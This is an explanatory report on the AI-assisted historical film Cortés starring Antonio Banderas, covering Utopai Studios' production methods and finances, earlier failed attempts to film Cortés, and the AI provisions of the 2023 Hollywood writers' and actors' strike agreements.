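# Antonio Banderas, the AI-assisted film Cortés and Hollywood's dispute over AI

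## The October 2026 announcement and the terms needed to follow it

*Cortés* is a historical film, now in production, about the Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire. It stars the Oscar-nominated Spanish actor Antonio Banderas as the conquistador Hernán Cortés. Utopai Studios and Ex Machina Studios, two companies that build their work around artificial intelligence, are making the film together and announced his casting on 12 October 2026. The news drew notice because Hollywood is in a long dispute over AI, much of it about how the technology will affect the jobs of actors and writers.

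The trade magazine *Variety* first reported the story. According to Diario de Cultura's *Antonio Banderas interpretará a Hernán Cortés en una superproducción* (2026), a reprint of an Infobae report, Paul Mignot directs the film and Nicholas Kazan, an Oscar nominee for *Reversal of Fortune* (1990), wrote the screenplay. Kazan has been trying to get it filmed for more than thirty years. The companies plan to release the film in 2027. Mignot is French and co-directed *Vaincre ou mourir*, according to Souvestre's *Antonio Banderas* (2026), published in the French trade daily Satellifacts.

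The story opens in Cuba in 1519, where Cortés, a soldier hungry for glory, takes command of an expedition to Yucatán. Once ashore, he meets Marina (known in history books as La Malinche), an enslaved Indigenous woman whose gift for languages makes her indispensable to him. As he advances through fragile alliances, faith and fear, she watches him turn from an outlaw into a self-proclaimed messiah. K5 International's *Cortés*, a longer synopsis from the film's sales agent, continues through the burning of the ships and the capture of the emperor Moctezuma to the ruin of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. Staging all this by conventional means would require a fleet, several armies and a recreation of the lost city. Utopai Studios' *Cortés*, the company's page for the film, says its AI tools will help overcome the "scale and cost limitations" that had kept the script off the screen, and promises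 that the filmmakers will stay in control.

Utopai and Ex Machina are each paying for half of the film, according to *ИИ, индейцы и Антонио Бандерас*, a summary of the *Variety* story on the Russian film site Фильм Про. Utopai takes the United States, Canada, Asia, the Middle East and Africa, while Ex Machina sells the film in Europe, Latin America and Australia. Distributors often buy rights before a film is made. In such a presale, the distributor pays or commits to pay for the right to show the film in its country, and the producer uses the deal to help finance the shoot. *Cortés* seems to have had presales already. In July 2026, 封面新闻's *25岁掌舵10亿美元估值AI影视独角兽 沈思琪*, a Chinese article that draws on an interview with Utopai's chief executive, Cecilia Shen, reported buyers in Germany and Brazil (both in Ex Machina's territory) and other markets for the rights to *Cortés* and to a "space opera"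 that the two companies are making together.

Utopai is an AI studio, a company that produces its own films or series and builds its production around generative AI. The term as used here excludes streaming services that try out AI tools on one of their series and firms that only sell the tools. Utopai began as a software start-up, and Creative Bloq's *An AI startup just became a film studio* quotes Shen on the aim of having "generative technology" in a production "from the start". Utopai Studios also takes on projects with outside film-makers through partnerships and joint ventures. Ex Machina is newer, founded in January 2026 to make series and feature films. It promises an "ethical" use of AI that puts the artist first, in the wording that La Capital's *Antonio Banderas interpretará a Hernán Cortés en una película con IA* (2026) took from Utopai's website. This is the company's own description,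 and nobody outside it has yet had a finished film to judge it by. Ex Machina's head, Marco Weber, was co-chief executive of Utopai when Utopai Studios launched, so the partners in this equal split know each other well.

Both heads emphasised humanity when they praised Banderas, perhaps because they have an AI-assisted film to sell. Shen said, "Antonio brings the humanity needed at the centre of it," and Weber expects an "imposing, complex and deeply human" Cortés.

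Banderas's casting was public before October. The July 10 interview article names him three months before the announcement. K5 International's undated page also lists him as Cortés, but with Martin Weisz as director. Utopai's page, also undated, credits Alex Proyas instead and gives the release as "to be announced". The October reports all name Mignot as director, and it is unclear when or why the director changed. Banderas had signed up once before to play Cortés from a Kazan script, in a project that GamesRadar's *Antonio Banderas conquers all* reported under the title *Conquistador*.

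The News International's *Antonio Banderas becomes latest celebrity to team up with AI studio* (2026) noted on the day of the announcement that Banderas had not yet spoken publicly about working with an AI studio, and he does not appear to have done so by early December. He had talked about AI in general two weeks before the announcement, on 28 September, when he described people as hounded by AI and by not knowing whether what they see at the cinema or on television is real. Europa Press' *Antonio Banderas asegura que el teatro es "refugio para la verdad"* (2026) quoted him as saying that the theatre offers something real, "a refuge for truth". Libertad Digital's *Antonio Banderas lanza una contundente advertencia* (2026) adds that the occasion was an award marking sixty years of the San Miguel brewery in his native Málaga, and that he gave as his reason that on a stage one group of people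 faces another, which will never change.

Banderas's name had been on *Cortés* since July at the latest, so those remarks do not mark a change of heart about the film. They do not clearly contradict his part in it either, because he was praising the stage, in a speech that also covered the theatre he founded in Málaga, and according to the reports he laid down no rule about how people should make films. Still, the unease he described is about audiences who cannot tell what is real, and a film that puts a living actor into a computer-made Tenochtitlan is unlikely to ease it.

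### Two likely misreadings

Several headlines suggested that AI is making the film. Arteaga's *Antonio Banderas interpretará a Hernán Cortés en una película hecha con IA* (2026) calls it "made with AI", El Financiero's *Antonio Banderas conquistará México* (2026) calls it "created with AI", and the Indian portal webindia123's *Antonio Banderas to star in AI feature film 'Cortes'* (2026) calls it "powered by AI". Souvestre's phrase, a film "integrating" AI, is closer to the companies' own descriptions.

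According to the July article, Banderas performs live, the crew captures his gaze and emotion, and the production then places that performance in digital surroundings that Utopai's software builds. This description is the article's own, not a quotation from Shen, so it may simplify, but it matches what Utopai says of its tools. It makes *Cortés* a hybrid production, meaning a film in which real actors perform for the camera and AI makes or alters part of what surrounds them. Utopai also has a film generated entirely by AI on its slate, a version of the Chinese classic *Journey to the West*, according to Фильм Про. The Film Catalogue's sales listing for *Cortés* files it under animation as well as action and adventure, but this is weak evidence against a live performance by Banderas, since the animation label could simply reflect how much of the picture a computer will draw.

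The July article describes Banderas acting in person and mentions no digital replica, which is a computer-made copy of a real, identifiable performer's voice or likeness. It is therefore also a misreading to say that he has rented out a replica of himself. The plainest recent example of a replica is the AI-generated Val Kilmer in *As Deep as the Grave*; nothing comparable has come out about Banderas. The producers had cast Kilmer, who died in 2025, years before, but he was by then too ill to work, the writer-director Coerte Voorhees explained in a *Variety* article quoted by goldberg.art (2026). Voorhees insists that "this is what Val wanted".

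That is not proof, because actors' contracts are private. Utopai's chief executive, Shen, is also not opposed to replicas on principle. In the same July interview, Shen argued that technology should amplify a great performance, not replace it, but then gave bringing Bruce Lee back to the screen as a worthwhile use. The article also describes a good actor becoming a kind of AI asset, able to appear in projects in other languages and genres. Even if an actor performs in person, some images of them in the finished film may not come straight from the camera. Banderas therefore appears set to play the part himself, and no licence for a copy of him is known, but it is unclear how far the software may retouch his performance.

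### From planning a shot to inventing an actor

AI can enter a film at almost any stage, and a headline with "AI" in it could refer to any of them.

The least visible use is in planning. Previsualisation, or previz, is a rough 3D or drawn version of a scene, made to work out cameras and action before the final images exist. If the director wants the camera to follow Cortés along a causeway into Tenochtitlan, a city of plain grey blocks is enough to show where the camera can travel and what will be in shot, while the plan is still easy to change. Utopai Studios took on Opsis, a previz specialist, as a partner at its launch. It lists previz alongside building 3D worlds and "cinematic rendering", which turns a 3D scene into finished-looking pictures. The company's own list therefore includes both planning work that the audience never sees and the images that appear on screen.

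The next category is changes to footage that a camera has already recorded. These are part of visual effects, the images that artists add to or change in filmed material during or after the shoot. An artist might paint out a power line behind a sixteenth-century soldier or put sails in an empty harbour. Visual effects are much older than generative AI, and artists have long used computers to make them. A generative video model is a newer tool, a system trained on video that produces new moving images from text, pictures or other footage. It can turn a written request for a Spanish ship dropping anchor at dawn into a clip of a ship that nobody built or filmed. If the input is a shot of an actor on a bare stage, the model may produce a shot of the same actor on a beach.

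The Netflix series *The Eternaut* is an example of limited AI use. An Argentine cast and crew made it with AI tools that saved time and money, according to an article by Armstrong for City St George's, University of London. Armstrong also quotes a recurring question about such tools, which is whether their makers trained them on copyrighted works. That concern applies whether a studio uses a model for a single shot or to generate a whole film.

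According to the July article, *Cortés* will use AI more extensively than *The Eternaut*, since the software is to supply the world around the actor and not just a repair or an extra. A film, unlike a single clip, needs continuity, with the same face, costume, place and light from one shot to the next. If Cortés has a dent in his helmet when he steps off the boat, the close-up must show the dent on the same side. On an ordinary set, using the same physical helmet largely ensures this. A video model that generates each shot from scratch has no physical helmet to keep the dent consistent.

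Utopai says that its production software, PAI, solves this. The version released in June 2026 plans characters, settings and shots before it generates any pictures, and fixes elements of the script as "persistent identities". The director PJ Ace used it to make a mock-historical disaster film of about three minutes, in which George Washington wields a Gatling gun. He reported that faces and scenery stayed consistent across dozens of shots. The short is also an example of generated scenes in the strict sense, made without an actor or a location. *Cortés* is much longer, at two hours according to The Film Catalogue, but it has a real actor's face to work from.

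At the far end, the model also supplies the performer. This can be a digital replica, like Kilmer's, or a synthetic performer, an AI-made character that looks like a human actor but copies no identifiable one. The usual example of a synthetic performer is Tilly Norwood, created by the company Particle6. She is to have top billing in a feature called *Misaligned* and, according to an IBM article on the technology behind her, may be the first artificial character to get that in a full-length film. An earlier sketch with her reportedly used ten separate pieces of AI software. Replicas and synthetic performers can look alike on screen, but they raise different problems. The person a replica copies, or that person's family, can agree, refuse or ask for money. Tilly Norwood has no such person behind her, and the complaint comes instead from actors who might have had the part.

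The News International described Hollywood as divided over whether film-makers should use AI and how much. Charlize Theron addressed something closer to the first question in September 2026, when she said in Mexico City that no technology will replace the magic of cinema, and that people in film must work to make a trip to the cinema feel like an event. Her remarks, reported by Vila Camino (2026) in *Charlize Theron reivindica el cine frente al auge de la IA*, were more a defence of cinema than a call for a ban. Ben Affleck's remarks in October concern the second question. He said that he had used AI "for many things" on his new film but that the result was still "very human", and he admitted to some qualms, as Cuesta (2026) reported in *Ben Affleck confiesa haber usado IA en su nueva película*. The producers of *Cortés* have chosen to use AI, but Shen and Weber did not specify in their published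 October remarks how much of the film a model will generate.

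## From an unfilmed screenplay to an AI studio, up to 2025

Nicholas Kazan began trying to get a film made about Cortés in the mid-1990s or earlier. "It was always impossible: too big, too expensive, just always 'too,'" he said in 2025, in Leo Barraclough's launch article on Utopai Studios' site. Kazan is a son of the director Elia Kazan, as Diario de Cultura mentioned, and had written *At Close Range*, *Fallen* and *Reversal of Fortune*. Studio executives and producers praised the Cortés screenplay, according to a second article on the site, but Kazan could not find a partner willing to take on a film of that size.

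The people who now tell this story have an interest in telling it, since an "unfilmable" script is good advertising for a company with a new way of filming. But press reports from the 2000s show that Kazan was trying to get his script filmed, and that a Cortés film based on it once came within months of a planned shoot.

### *Conquistador* and its rivals

In April 2006 the trade paper Screen Daily reported that Banderas would play Cortés in *Conquistador*, a $40 million Spanish-language epic with a screenplay by Kazan. (The online copy is undated, but it mentions that Banderas's dance drama *Take the Lead* was opening in North America that weekend.) Andrucha Waddington, a Brazilian who had recently made *House of Sand*, was to direct. Gianni Nunnari's company Hollywood Gang was producing the film, Relativity Media had arranged the financing, and Wild Bunch was handling foreign sales. Nunnari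 said he had imagined Banderas in the part from the start. Banderas was 45 that spring and is now 66. The real Cortés was about 34 when he sailed for Mexico.

*Conquistador* had the same outline as *Cortés*. Waddington compared the story to landing on the moon and finding a civilisation already there. It is unclear how much of the *Conquistador* script survives in *Cortés*, but Kazan's thirty years of trying to get the story filmed presumably include it.

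The film would have been the most expensive Spanish-language film ever made, according to MovieWeb's *Conquistador Picture Coming to Life*, which relayed a *Variety* story from before Banderas joined. Carlos Bardem, a writer and the brother of the actor Javier Bardem, had translated the screenplay into Spanish. Some of the dialogue was to be in Mayan and Nahuatl, according to Empire's *Reign In Spain*. That choice suited the story, but it would not have made the film easier to sell in English-speaking countries, where the producers of a $40 million film would normally hope to earn back much of their money.

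Filming was to begin in September 2006, and MovieWeb's *Antonio Banderas to Conquer Cortes in Conquistador* gave 2007 for the release, but neither happened. The most likely reason is money, though this is a guess because none of the companies seems to have explained what went wrong. Less than six months before the planned start, Wild Bunch was still talking to a Spanish company, Morena Films, about joining as co-producer. Producers who have their money in place have usually settled which countries they will film in, but the locations kept changing: Brazil and its neighbours in *Variety*, Spain and Mexico in Screen Daily, and all of these regions in Empire.

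A few years later, Waddington made a Spanish period film, *Lope*, about the playwright Lope de Vega. It cost $20 million, half of what *Conquistador* needed, and took ten years to develop, including a period at Columbia Pictures. According to Screen Daily, the money came from three Spanish broadcasters, the national film institute, private investors, the producers themselves, and Brazilian companies using two different tax incentives. Jordi Gasull, one of the producers, said backing from a major national television network was very important for financing a Spanish film, but the reports on *Conquistador* mention no broadcaster.

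Other attempts to film Cortés ran into similar trouble. In *La visión de los (cineastas) vencidos*, an essay on these failures, the Mexican screenwriter and director González Mello (2021) wrote that some production company, usually American, announces a Cortés project every five or ten years. Orson Welles imagined one in 1940, with himself as Cortés. González Mello added that such an announcement requires only a star, a famous director and a vague reference to an imminent shoot. Kazan's project had more than that in 2006, but it still wasn't made.

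The rival project that got furthest was *Cortés y Moctezuma*, a four-hour series from Amazon and Steven Spielberg's company Amblin, with Javier Bardem as Cortés. It grew out of a 205-page screenplay that Dalton Trumbo wrote in 1965, according to SlashFilm's *The Canceled Steven Spielberg Miniseries That Could Have Become A Classic*. The crew had been filming in Mexico for two weeks when the pandemic stopped them in 2020. JoBlo's *Javier Bardem's Cortés y Moctezuma mini-series will not resume production* reported that Amazon and Amblin later abandoned the series because restarting would cost too much. The case shows how vulnerable a production is when it depends on enormous sets and hundreds of extras, but it doesn't prove that the conquest is too expensive to film, since the pandemic halted the series, not the original budget.

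Cost may not be the only reason for the shortage of Cortés films. In her University of Granada doctoral thesis, *Descubridores, conquistadores e indígenas de América en el cine*, Ruiz Pleguezuelos (2021) found few feature films about the conquest of Mexico and none with Cortés as the protagonist. She attributes this to the painfulness of the subject. The conquest did terrible damage to the peoples of Mexico, a "black legend" surrounds Cortés, and both Spain and Mexico avoided the topic for a long time. Even if AI made a Cortés film cheap, an investor worried about offending audiences in both countries would still have a reason to refuse it.

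Cortés's story has reached television, most fully in the eight-part *Hernán* (2019). According to Ramos-Weiner (2019), in *Dopamine and Onza*, one of its producers described it as the largest investment by independent companies in a Spanish-language series. The makers of *Conquistador* and *Cortés y Moctezuma* made similar boasts. Three Cortés projects in about fifteen years each promised to set some spending record for Spanish-language productions, which is decent evidence for Kazan's "too expensive", even though one of them reached the screen.

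### Where an epic's money goes

Film budgets usually have two main parts. "Above the line" covers the script and the pay of the producers, the director and the leading actors. Almost everything else is "below the line", from carpenters and costumes to hotels, cameras and visual effects. A drama about two people in a flat can be cheap below the line even with a famous cast. Epics are expensive below the line, and a film about the conquest of Mexico is expensive in nearly every category.

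The cost of crowds is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a production hires 500 extras, about the number of men Cortés is said to have had, and each costs $200 a day in wages, food, transport and costume. (These are invented round numbers, not figures from *Cortés*.) The crowd costs $100,000 a day, or $2 million for twenty days, for the Spanish side alone. The extras also slow filming, because the crew has to get 500 people into armour before the first shot and back into position before the second.

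The city is harder to recreate because no existing town can stand in for Tenochtitlan, as two Moroccan towns did for Madrid in *Lope*. The team on that film rejected Madrid and Lisbon because the streets were too narrow for the cameras and had changed too much since the sixteenth century. A producer said the Moroccan towns looked exactly as Madrid had 400 years ago, and a local council lent the team an old stable for the interiors in return for some of the period objects made for the film. The Spaniards destroyed Tenochtitlan, and Mexico City covers the site, so a director has to build the Aztec capital or have artists draw it. González Mello recalled that pre-Hispanic idols and pyramids of textured polystyrene for *Cortés y Moctezuma* filled the Churubusco studios in Mexico City for months.

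A replica ship adds to a film's costs because it needs a crew who can sail it, safety boats and weather that matches earlier shots. The march inland adds jungle and mountain locations, and each change of location means moving trucks and arranging beds and permits for a few hundred people. The *Conquistador* production would have done this in at least two countries.

Visual effects can replace some of the construction and travel, but artists make them shot by shot, so a battle seen from twenty angles can mean twenty separate jobs, and audiences notice when the money runs short. González Mello described productions with quite large budgets and digital tools in which Cortés's clash with the army of a rival, Pánfilo de Narváez, was reduced to a dozen Spaniards fighting in the undergrowth. In others, the conquistadors walked through a Tenochtitlan with empty streets and pyramids that looked like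 something from a video game. Utopai is therefore promising to improve on digital effects that have already disappointed, which is harder than replacing polystyrene sets.

Most of the other costs rise with the length of the shoot. The crew, equipment and hotel cost roughly the same per day whether it rains or the director gets six good shots. Lead actors are also paid more for a long shoot because it keeps them from other work.

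Generative AI could plausibly reduce the cost of crowds, cities, ships, travel and effects, but it does much less to reduce spending on the script, the star's fee, the music or the marketing. An epic attracted the companies more than a story set in a flat would have because more of its budget goes on things that generated images could replace. How much they save on *Cortés* depends on how they are making it.

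### Cybever and previz-to-video

Cecilia Shen, who co-founded the company that took up Kazan's script, was born in China and grew up in Toronto. She dropped out of the University of Waterloo during the pandemic and worked on AI at the Royal Bank of Canada, according to Forbes' *Meet The 25-Year-Old Vying To Become Hollywood's First AI Movie Mogul* (2026). She then moved to X, Google's laboratory for long-shot projects, where she met Jie Yang, a research lead and software engineer. In 2022 they founded Cybever, with Yang as chief technology officer, to make AI tools that generate 3D environments for video games, and the company later moved into film and television.

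Shen had worked on agricultural robots at X, and the second launch article on Utopai Studios' site connects that work to Shen's interest in digital worlds. A robot in a field needs the position of each plant in space, and a picture is not enough. Shen came to think that structured 3D was the key to both robotics and digital worlds.

Cybever used the same idea in a method it called previz-to-video. The method uses the rough version of a scene as raw material for the finished shot, whereas after ordinary previz other people build or draw everything again at full quality.

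In the shot from the previous section, Cortés walks along a causeway into Tenochtitlan. Work on it starts with a 3D scene, which Cybever's software can produce from a written description. The scene is a set of objects with sizes and positions rather than a flat picture, so an artist can widen the causeway or move a temple without changing anything else.

Next, the film-makers add plain stand-in figures for Cortés, Marina and the soldiers, and decide where they walk and how fast. They also place a virtual camera and choose its height, lens and path. When they play the scene through that camera, they get a rough video in which the movement is right but the images aren't beautiful.

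A generative video model then turns this rough video into a finished-looking one, replacing grey blocks with stone and a blue sheet with water. This kind of step is called video-to-video. Video-to-video systems commonly guide the model with information from the rough version, such as each point's distance from the camera, the outlines of objects and each figure's pose. The model can generate new surface detail for a temple wall, but it is supposed to keep the wall in the same place.

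People then revise the result. Utopai Studios' *Can AI Make a Movie?* describes directors reworking shots with artists and discarding many takes. This is the company's own account, but it fits what users of video models would expect, since the first attempt is seldom worth keeping.

A text prompt gives far less control over space. "Cortés walks along a causeway towards a great temple" does not specify how wide the causeway is, how many steps he takes or whether the camera is at his shoulder or above the lake. A longer prompt helps a little, but words are a poor way to give measurements, and the model may not follow all of them. If the director wants to change only the camera height, a new prompt may change the causeway too. With a 3D scene, the director lowers the camera and runs the last step again.

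The advantage grows when one shot has to match another. If the film cuts from Cortés's face to what he sees, both shots use the same model of the city, so the temple should be in the right place in each. A historical adviser could also check the plan of the city before anyone spends money on finished images.

The layout's grey figures lack details such as faces and embroidery on their sleeves. If only the layout guided the model, the dent in Cortés's helmet could still change position from shot to shot, which is the sort of problem Utopai later built PAI to address. There is also a trade-off in how closely the model follows the rough video. People may move as stiffly as the stand-ins if it follows the video very closely, but the walls may shift if it follows loosely.

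Shen and Marco Weber, the film producer who was running the company with her by 2025, presented film-makers' control as the purpose of the technology. In World Screen's *AI Tech Startup Rebrands as Utopai Studios*, they said they wanted the film-maker's detailed vision on the screen, not "an inconsistent resemblance of it, made by a machine". Henrik Fett, the head of the previz company Opsis, called the early results extraordinary and far beyond anything else available. Fett was a partner of Utopai and therefore not neutral, but he does know the older methods, since his company worked on *Game of Thrones* and *Wicked*.

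### Why the company chose to own films

In 2025 Cybever renamed itself Utopai Studios and announced that it would now make its own films and series. Shen had doubted for some time that selling tools was a good business. In a podcast interview that year, she said that a company that only provides tools to Hollywood ends up as part of the crew and does not "capture the real value".

Her reasoning is easy to follow, because a toolmaker earns a fee that falls when a competitor offers something similar for less. There were many competitors. Forbes cited an industry report that counted more than 65 new AI studios since 2022. The owner of a film can sell it country by country and again to streaming services, and can make a sequel. If AI makes an epic much cheaper to produce, the owner also keeps the whole saving, most of which would go to the customers if the company only sold them the tools.

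The owner also bears the losses. A studio pays for software once and cannot recover the money from the toolmaker if the film fails, but a company that has put up half the budget can lose that money. The launch coverage compared Utopai with Pixar, which turned from graphics technology to storytelling. The two companies were also alike in not carrying all the risk themselves, which the article did not mention. Disney financed and distributed Pixar's first feature, *Toy Story*, while Utopai sold rights in advance.

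Weber, an independent producer whose credits include *The Thirteenth Floor* and *Igby Goes Down*, made this possible. Weber had been Cybever's acting chairman before the change of name, now heads Ex Machina, and brought Kazan's script to the company. According to Startup Recipe, citing Forbes, Weber also holds the rights to *Cortés*, which probably helps to explain why Ex Machina has an equal share in the film.

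The *Cortés* of 2025 was a different project from the one that Banderas's casting made famous, and the launch articles do not mention him. Utopai planned two films of about 100 minutes each, with Weber and Kazan producing and Kirk Petruccelli, the company's chief creative officer, directing. Petruccelli had been a production designer on *Blade*, *The Patriot* and *Midway*. Production designers are responsible for how a film's world looks, so the choice made some sense for a method that starts by building that world.

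Utopai has since cut the plan to a single film and changed the director more than once. The Film Catalogue's synopsis for a 120-minute *Cortés* may still reflect the old plan. It ends on a ridge above Tenochtitlan with the words "Now destiny begins", which would suit the first of two films better than a single film about the conquest.

Kazan stressed that the facts of the conquest are disputed and said the aim was "to tell one story – not the story". He claimed only that the technology would let audiences witness the events "in some form".

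The second title at the launch was Project *Space*, now called *Space Nation*, an eight-episode series about young pilots who defend the Earth from aliens. A joint venture with the sales company K5 International was to represent everything Utopai made. World Screen reported that both titles had been presold, yet K5 still planned to take the series to MIPCOM, a television market, in October and *Cortés* to the American Film Market in November. This was probably because buyers in some countries had signed and K5 was looking for more.

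Utopai has kept to the strategy, though not strictly. By the summer of 2026 it was also backing other people's films, among them *Half Moon*, a Korean-German co-production by the director Hyo-joo Yang, according to ContentAsia's *AI* (2026). But it has also returned to selling tools. Startup Recipe describes *Cortés* and *Space Nation* as marketing for PAI, because they show other production companies what they could license. Pixar did much the same and still licenses the software it uses to render its own films. A poor result for *Cortés* would therefore hurt both Utopai's income from the film and its efforts to sell its tools.

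### What the $110 million counts

According to the second article about its launch, Utopai Studios was starting out "with $110 million in revenue for their upcoming projects" and had "booked" about that much worldwide. Neither project was close to finished.

Later descriptions are more careful. ifanr's *全球最大独立AI影视公司Utopai Studios跻身独角兽行列* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes the $110 million as presale income from the company's first two titles. Startup Recipe, again citing Forbes, is the most cautious. It says *Cortés* and *Space Nation* could together bring in as much as $110 million, provided the companies deliver the finished works, and more if other territories or a global streaming service buy them.

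In a typical presale, the distributor pays a deposit when it signs, often 10 or 20 per cent, and the rest when it receives the finished film. If Utopai's buyers signed on such terms (the contracts are private), $110 million in presales would have brought in $11 million to $22 million in cash at first. A producer can borrow against the remainder, but it normally cannot record the money as revenue until the film exists and the buyer is free to show it.

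Forbes estimated in May 2026 that Utopai's actual revenue in 2025 was less than $50 million. This is an outsider's estimate and an upper limit, so the true figure could be much lower. It most likely counts what the company earned that year from software or client work, and perhaps some of the deposits. The $110 million most likely counts everything that buyers had agreed to pay over several years for two things that did not yet exist, so both numbers can be right. But "revenue" was a generous word for the larger number, and anyone who read it in 2025 as a year's sales would have thought the company sold more than twice as much as it did.

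It is also unclear how much of the $110 million still belongs to Utopai. The figure predates Ex Machina. Ex Machina is now producing *Space Nation*, according to Variety India's *Utopai is revolutionizing storytelling as world's largest independent AI native film*. The known buyers of the two titles, in Germany and Brazil, are in Ex Machina's territory. Some of the money may therefore go to Ex Machina, Utopai's partner.

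Utopai still attracted investors. By May 2026 the retired basketball player Carmelo Anthony had invested about $5 million, by Forbes's estimate, at a valuation of $1 billion. Forbes called that valuation "astronomical" for a company that had not yet released a full-length film or series. It was more than twenty times Utopai's estimated revenue for 2025.

In October 2026, within two weeks of the Banderas announcement, ifanr reported that Utopai had raised $60 million, again at a valuation of $1 billion. Anthony had already invested at that valuation in the spring, although The Information's headline, *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off*, suggests that Utopai had only just become a unicorn, the industry's term for a private company worth at least $1 billion. Either the valuation did not change for five months or Anthony's investment was an early part of the same round.

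The $1 billion valuation applies the price of the newly sold shares to all the others, so it does not mean that anyone has paid that much. At that price, $60 million buys about 6 per cent of the company. The cash is a better guide to what Utopai can make. It is one and a half times *Conquistador*'s planned cost in 2006, without adjusting for inflation, but the company has more than twenty projects in development.

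## How the dispute in Hollywood took shape, 2023 to 2025

Cybever was still making tools for video games when Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike on 2 May 2023. The actors joined them on 14 July, the first time since 1960 that both unions had been on strike together. AI was one of the reasons for the strikes, and the agreements that ended them gave writers and actors their first detailed rules on generative AI. New contracts replaced both agreements in 2026, but many later arguments about AI in film trace back to what the negotiators settled or left open in 2023.

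### The writers' strike

Near the start of the writers' strike, TIME reported that the top priorities of the Writers Guild of America (WGA) were higher pay and better residuals, the payments writers get for repeat showings of their work. The guild wanted terms worth $429 million a year, and the studios had offered $86 million. The WGA (2023) estimated that the final deal was worth $233 million a year.

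OpenAI had released ChatGPT only a few months before the talks. Studios were already looking for ways to give more work to fewer writers, according to the guild's magazine, Written By, and AI could make this worse. A rewrite pays less than an original screenplay, so a producer could, for example, get a bad script about Cortés from a chatbot and then hire a writer to fix it at the lower rate. The writer would do most of the work and might also lose part of the credit.

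The Writers Guild of America (WGA) proposed that AI should not write or rewrite scripts or count as source material, and that nobody should train AI on its members' work. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios, rejected all of this in the spring and offered annual meetings about technology instead. By late September it had agreed that AI-written text could not count as literary or source material. A writer who reworked a machine's draft would therefore have the pay and standing of the first writer, as the WGA explains in *Know Your Rights* (2026). Under the agreement, companies also had to tell writers if any material they gave them came from AI. They could not make a writer use ChatGPT, though a writer could choose to use it if the company agreed.

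This still allowed a studio to generate a script, but it removed most of the saving if the studio then needed a guild writer to make the script usable, which was almost certain in 2023.

The two sides never agreed on rules for using scripts to train AI. In August the guild complained that the studios refused to write any, according to Bloomberg Law's *Screenwriters Say Studios' Offer on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2023). The final agreement only reserved the guild's right to argue later that such training broke the contract or the law.

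### The actors and the scanning dispute

Actors had more to fear, because AI could copy their faces and voices as well as their work. Three days into the strike, their union, SAG-AFTRA, published *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023), which accused the studios of wanting to scan extras, pay them for half a day and then use their likenesses for any purpose, forever, without consent. Gizmodo reported that the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, had made a similar accusation when he announced the strike, but had said "one day's pay".

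The studios called the claim false. According to the AMPTP's *Statement From Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers Regarding False Claim* (2023), their proposal let a company use an extra's replica only in the film the extra was hired for, and required consent and a further payment for any other use.

It is hard to say who was right without the text of the proposal. In a second statement, the AMPTP's *Statement from the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers*, the studios said they had "explicitly confirmed" to the union that the consent rule for later uses also covered extras. A clear draft would hardly have needed such confirmation, so the wording was probably ambiguous and each side described the reading that suited it. Neither statement addressed another of the union's charges, that the studios wanted to train AI on actors' performances without consent or pay.

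The actors' strike lasted 118 days. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), which set out the contract that followed, required a producer to get an actor's "clear and conspicuous" consent to make a digital replica. To use it in new scenes, the producer also had to give a "reasonably specific" description of the use. If the replica did work that the actor would otherwise have done in person, the producer had to pay the actor for the days it would have taken. For example, if a production hired an actor for one day at an invented rate of $1,200 to play one of Cortés's captains, then used a replica in scenes that would have taken four more days, it would owe the actor another $4,800, plus any residuals. Stars on Schedule F contracts got nothing extra, presumably because their fee already covered the whole film.

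Producers could not use replicas to avoid hiring the minimum number of extras that union rules required. They could still use "tiling", an older technique in which artists copy a small filmed crowd across the picture to make it look larger.

The terms on synthetic performers, which copy no identifiable actor, were much weaker. A producer who used one in a human role had to notify the union and bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any", but the two sides did not have to reach an agreement. The studios also promised regular meetings to discuss payment, "if any", for AI training.

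### The gaps that critics saw

Of the actors who voted, 78 per cent approved the contract, on a turnout of just over 38 per cent. AI was the main source of dissent, according to *SAG-AFTRA strike that crippled Hollywood is officially over* (Dalton, 2023). Crabtree-Ireland guessed that approval would have been about 99 per cent without the AI issue. The actor Matthew Modine, who sat on the union's board, opposed the deal with the slogan "Consent is surrender".

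Shaan Sharma, another board member who voted against the agreement, told the Los Angeles Times that companies could refuse to hire anyone who would not agree to a replica, so consent at the moment of hiring was "coercion" (*SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections*, 2023). The voice actor Sara Cravens had the same worry, according to Hyperallergic's *AI Protections Prove Polarizing Among SAG Members*.

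Other critics disliked the exceptions. Producers needed no consent for an alteration if the scene stayed "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". Actors found this wording vague. If a script has a character weep and the actress plays the scene dry-eyed, a studio could add tears and argue that the scene was now closer to the script. The contract also exempted a long list of post-production changes, including changes to pitch, tone and lip movements for foreign dubbing. Backstage's *Breaking Down the SAG-AFTRA/AMPTP Deal Summary* concluded that nearly anything done in post-production was exempt from the consent rule.

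The law firm DLA Piper (2023) saw the key omission as the synthetic performer that a company builds by training on real actors. Each actor might contribute something to the result, but none would be recognisable in it, so none could refuse or demand payment. The definition of a synthetic performer also covered only characters without a human voice, so a producer who hired a voice actor for an AI-generated face could argue that the character fell outside it. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* describes the stricter test in the 2026 contract. In 2023, however, the character Tilly Norwood was still two years away, and the issue was probably abstract for many negotiators.

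### Sora, Runway and *The Brutalist*

The dispute became much less abstract on 15 February 2024, when OpenAI showed Sora, a generative video model that could turn a written request into up to a minute of high-definition video. Much of the earlier research had worked with clips of a few seconds. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) reports that Sora often, though not always, kept people and objects consistent as the camera moved, but that it handled shattering glass badly and that long clips could become incoherent.

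The film-maker Tyler Perry saw the demonstrations and paused an $800 million expansion of his Atlanta studio. It would have added twelve sound stages, according to TheWrap's *Tyler Perry Halts $800 Million Expansion of Atlanta Studio*. Perry said he would no longer need to travel to Colorado for snow, since he could generate it from text, and that he was very worried about jobs. He was reacting to clips OpenAI had chosen, and the public could not use Sora until that December. But his alarm was harder to dismiss than a union's because he owned a studio and was holding back his own money.

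In the same month, the British director James Hawes told a parliamentary committee in London that AI might make realistic soap operas within three to five years. GZERO Media's *A night at the soap opera* says that Hawes had polled visual effects professionals and lawyers who advised the American writers. The poll was informal, and the earliest date in its forecast, February 2027, has not yet arrived.

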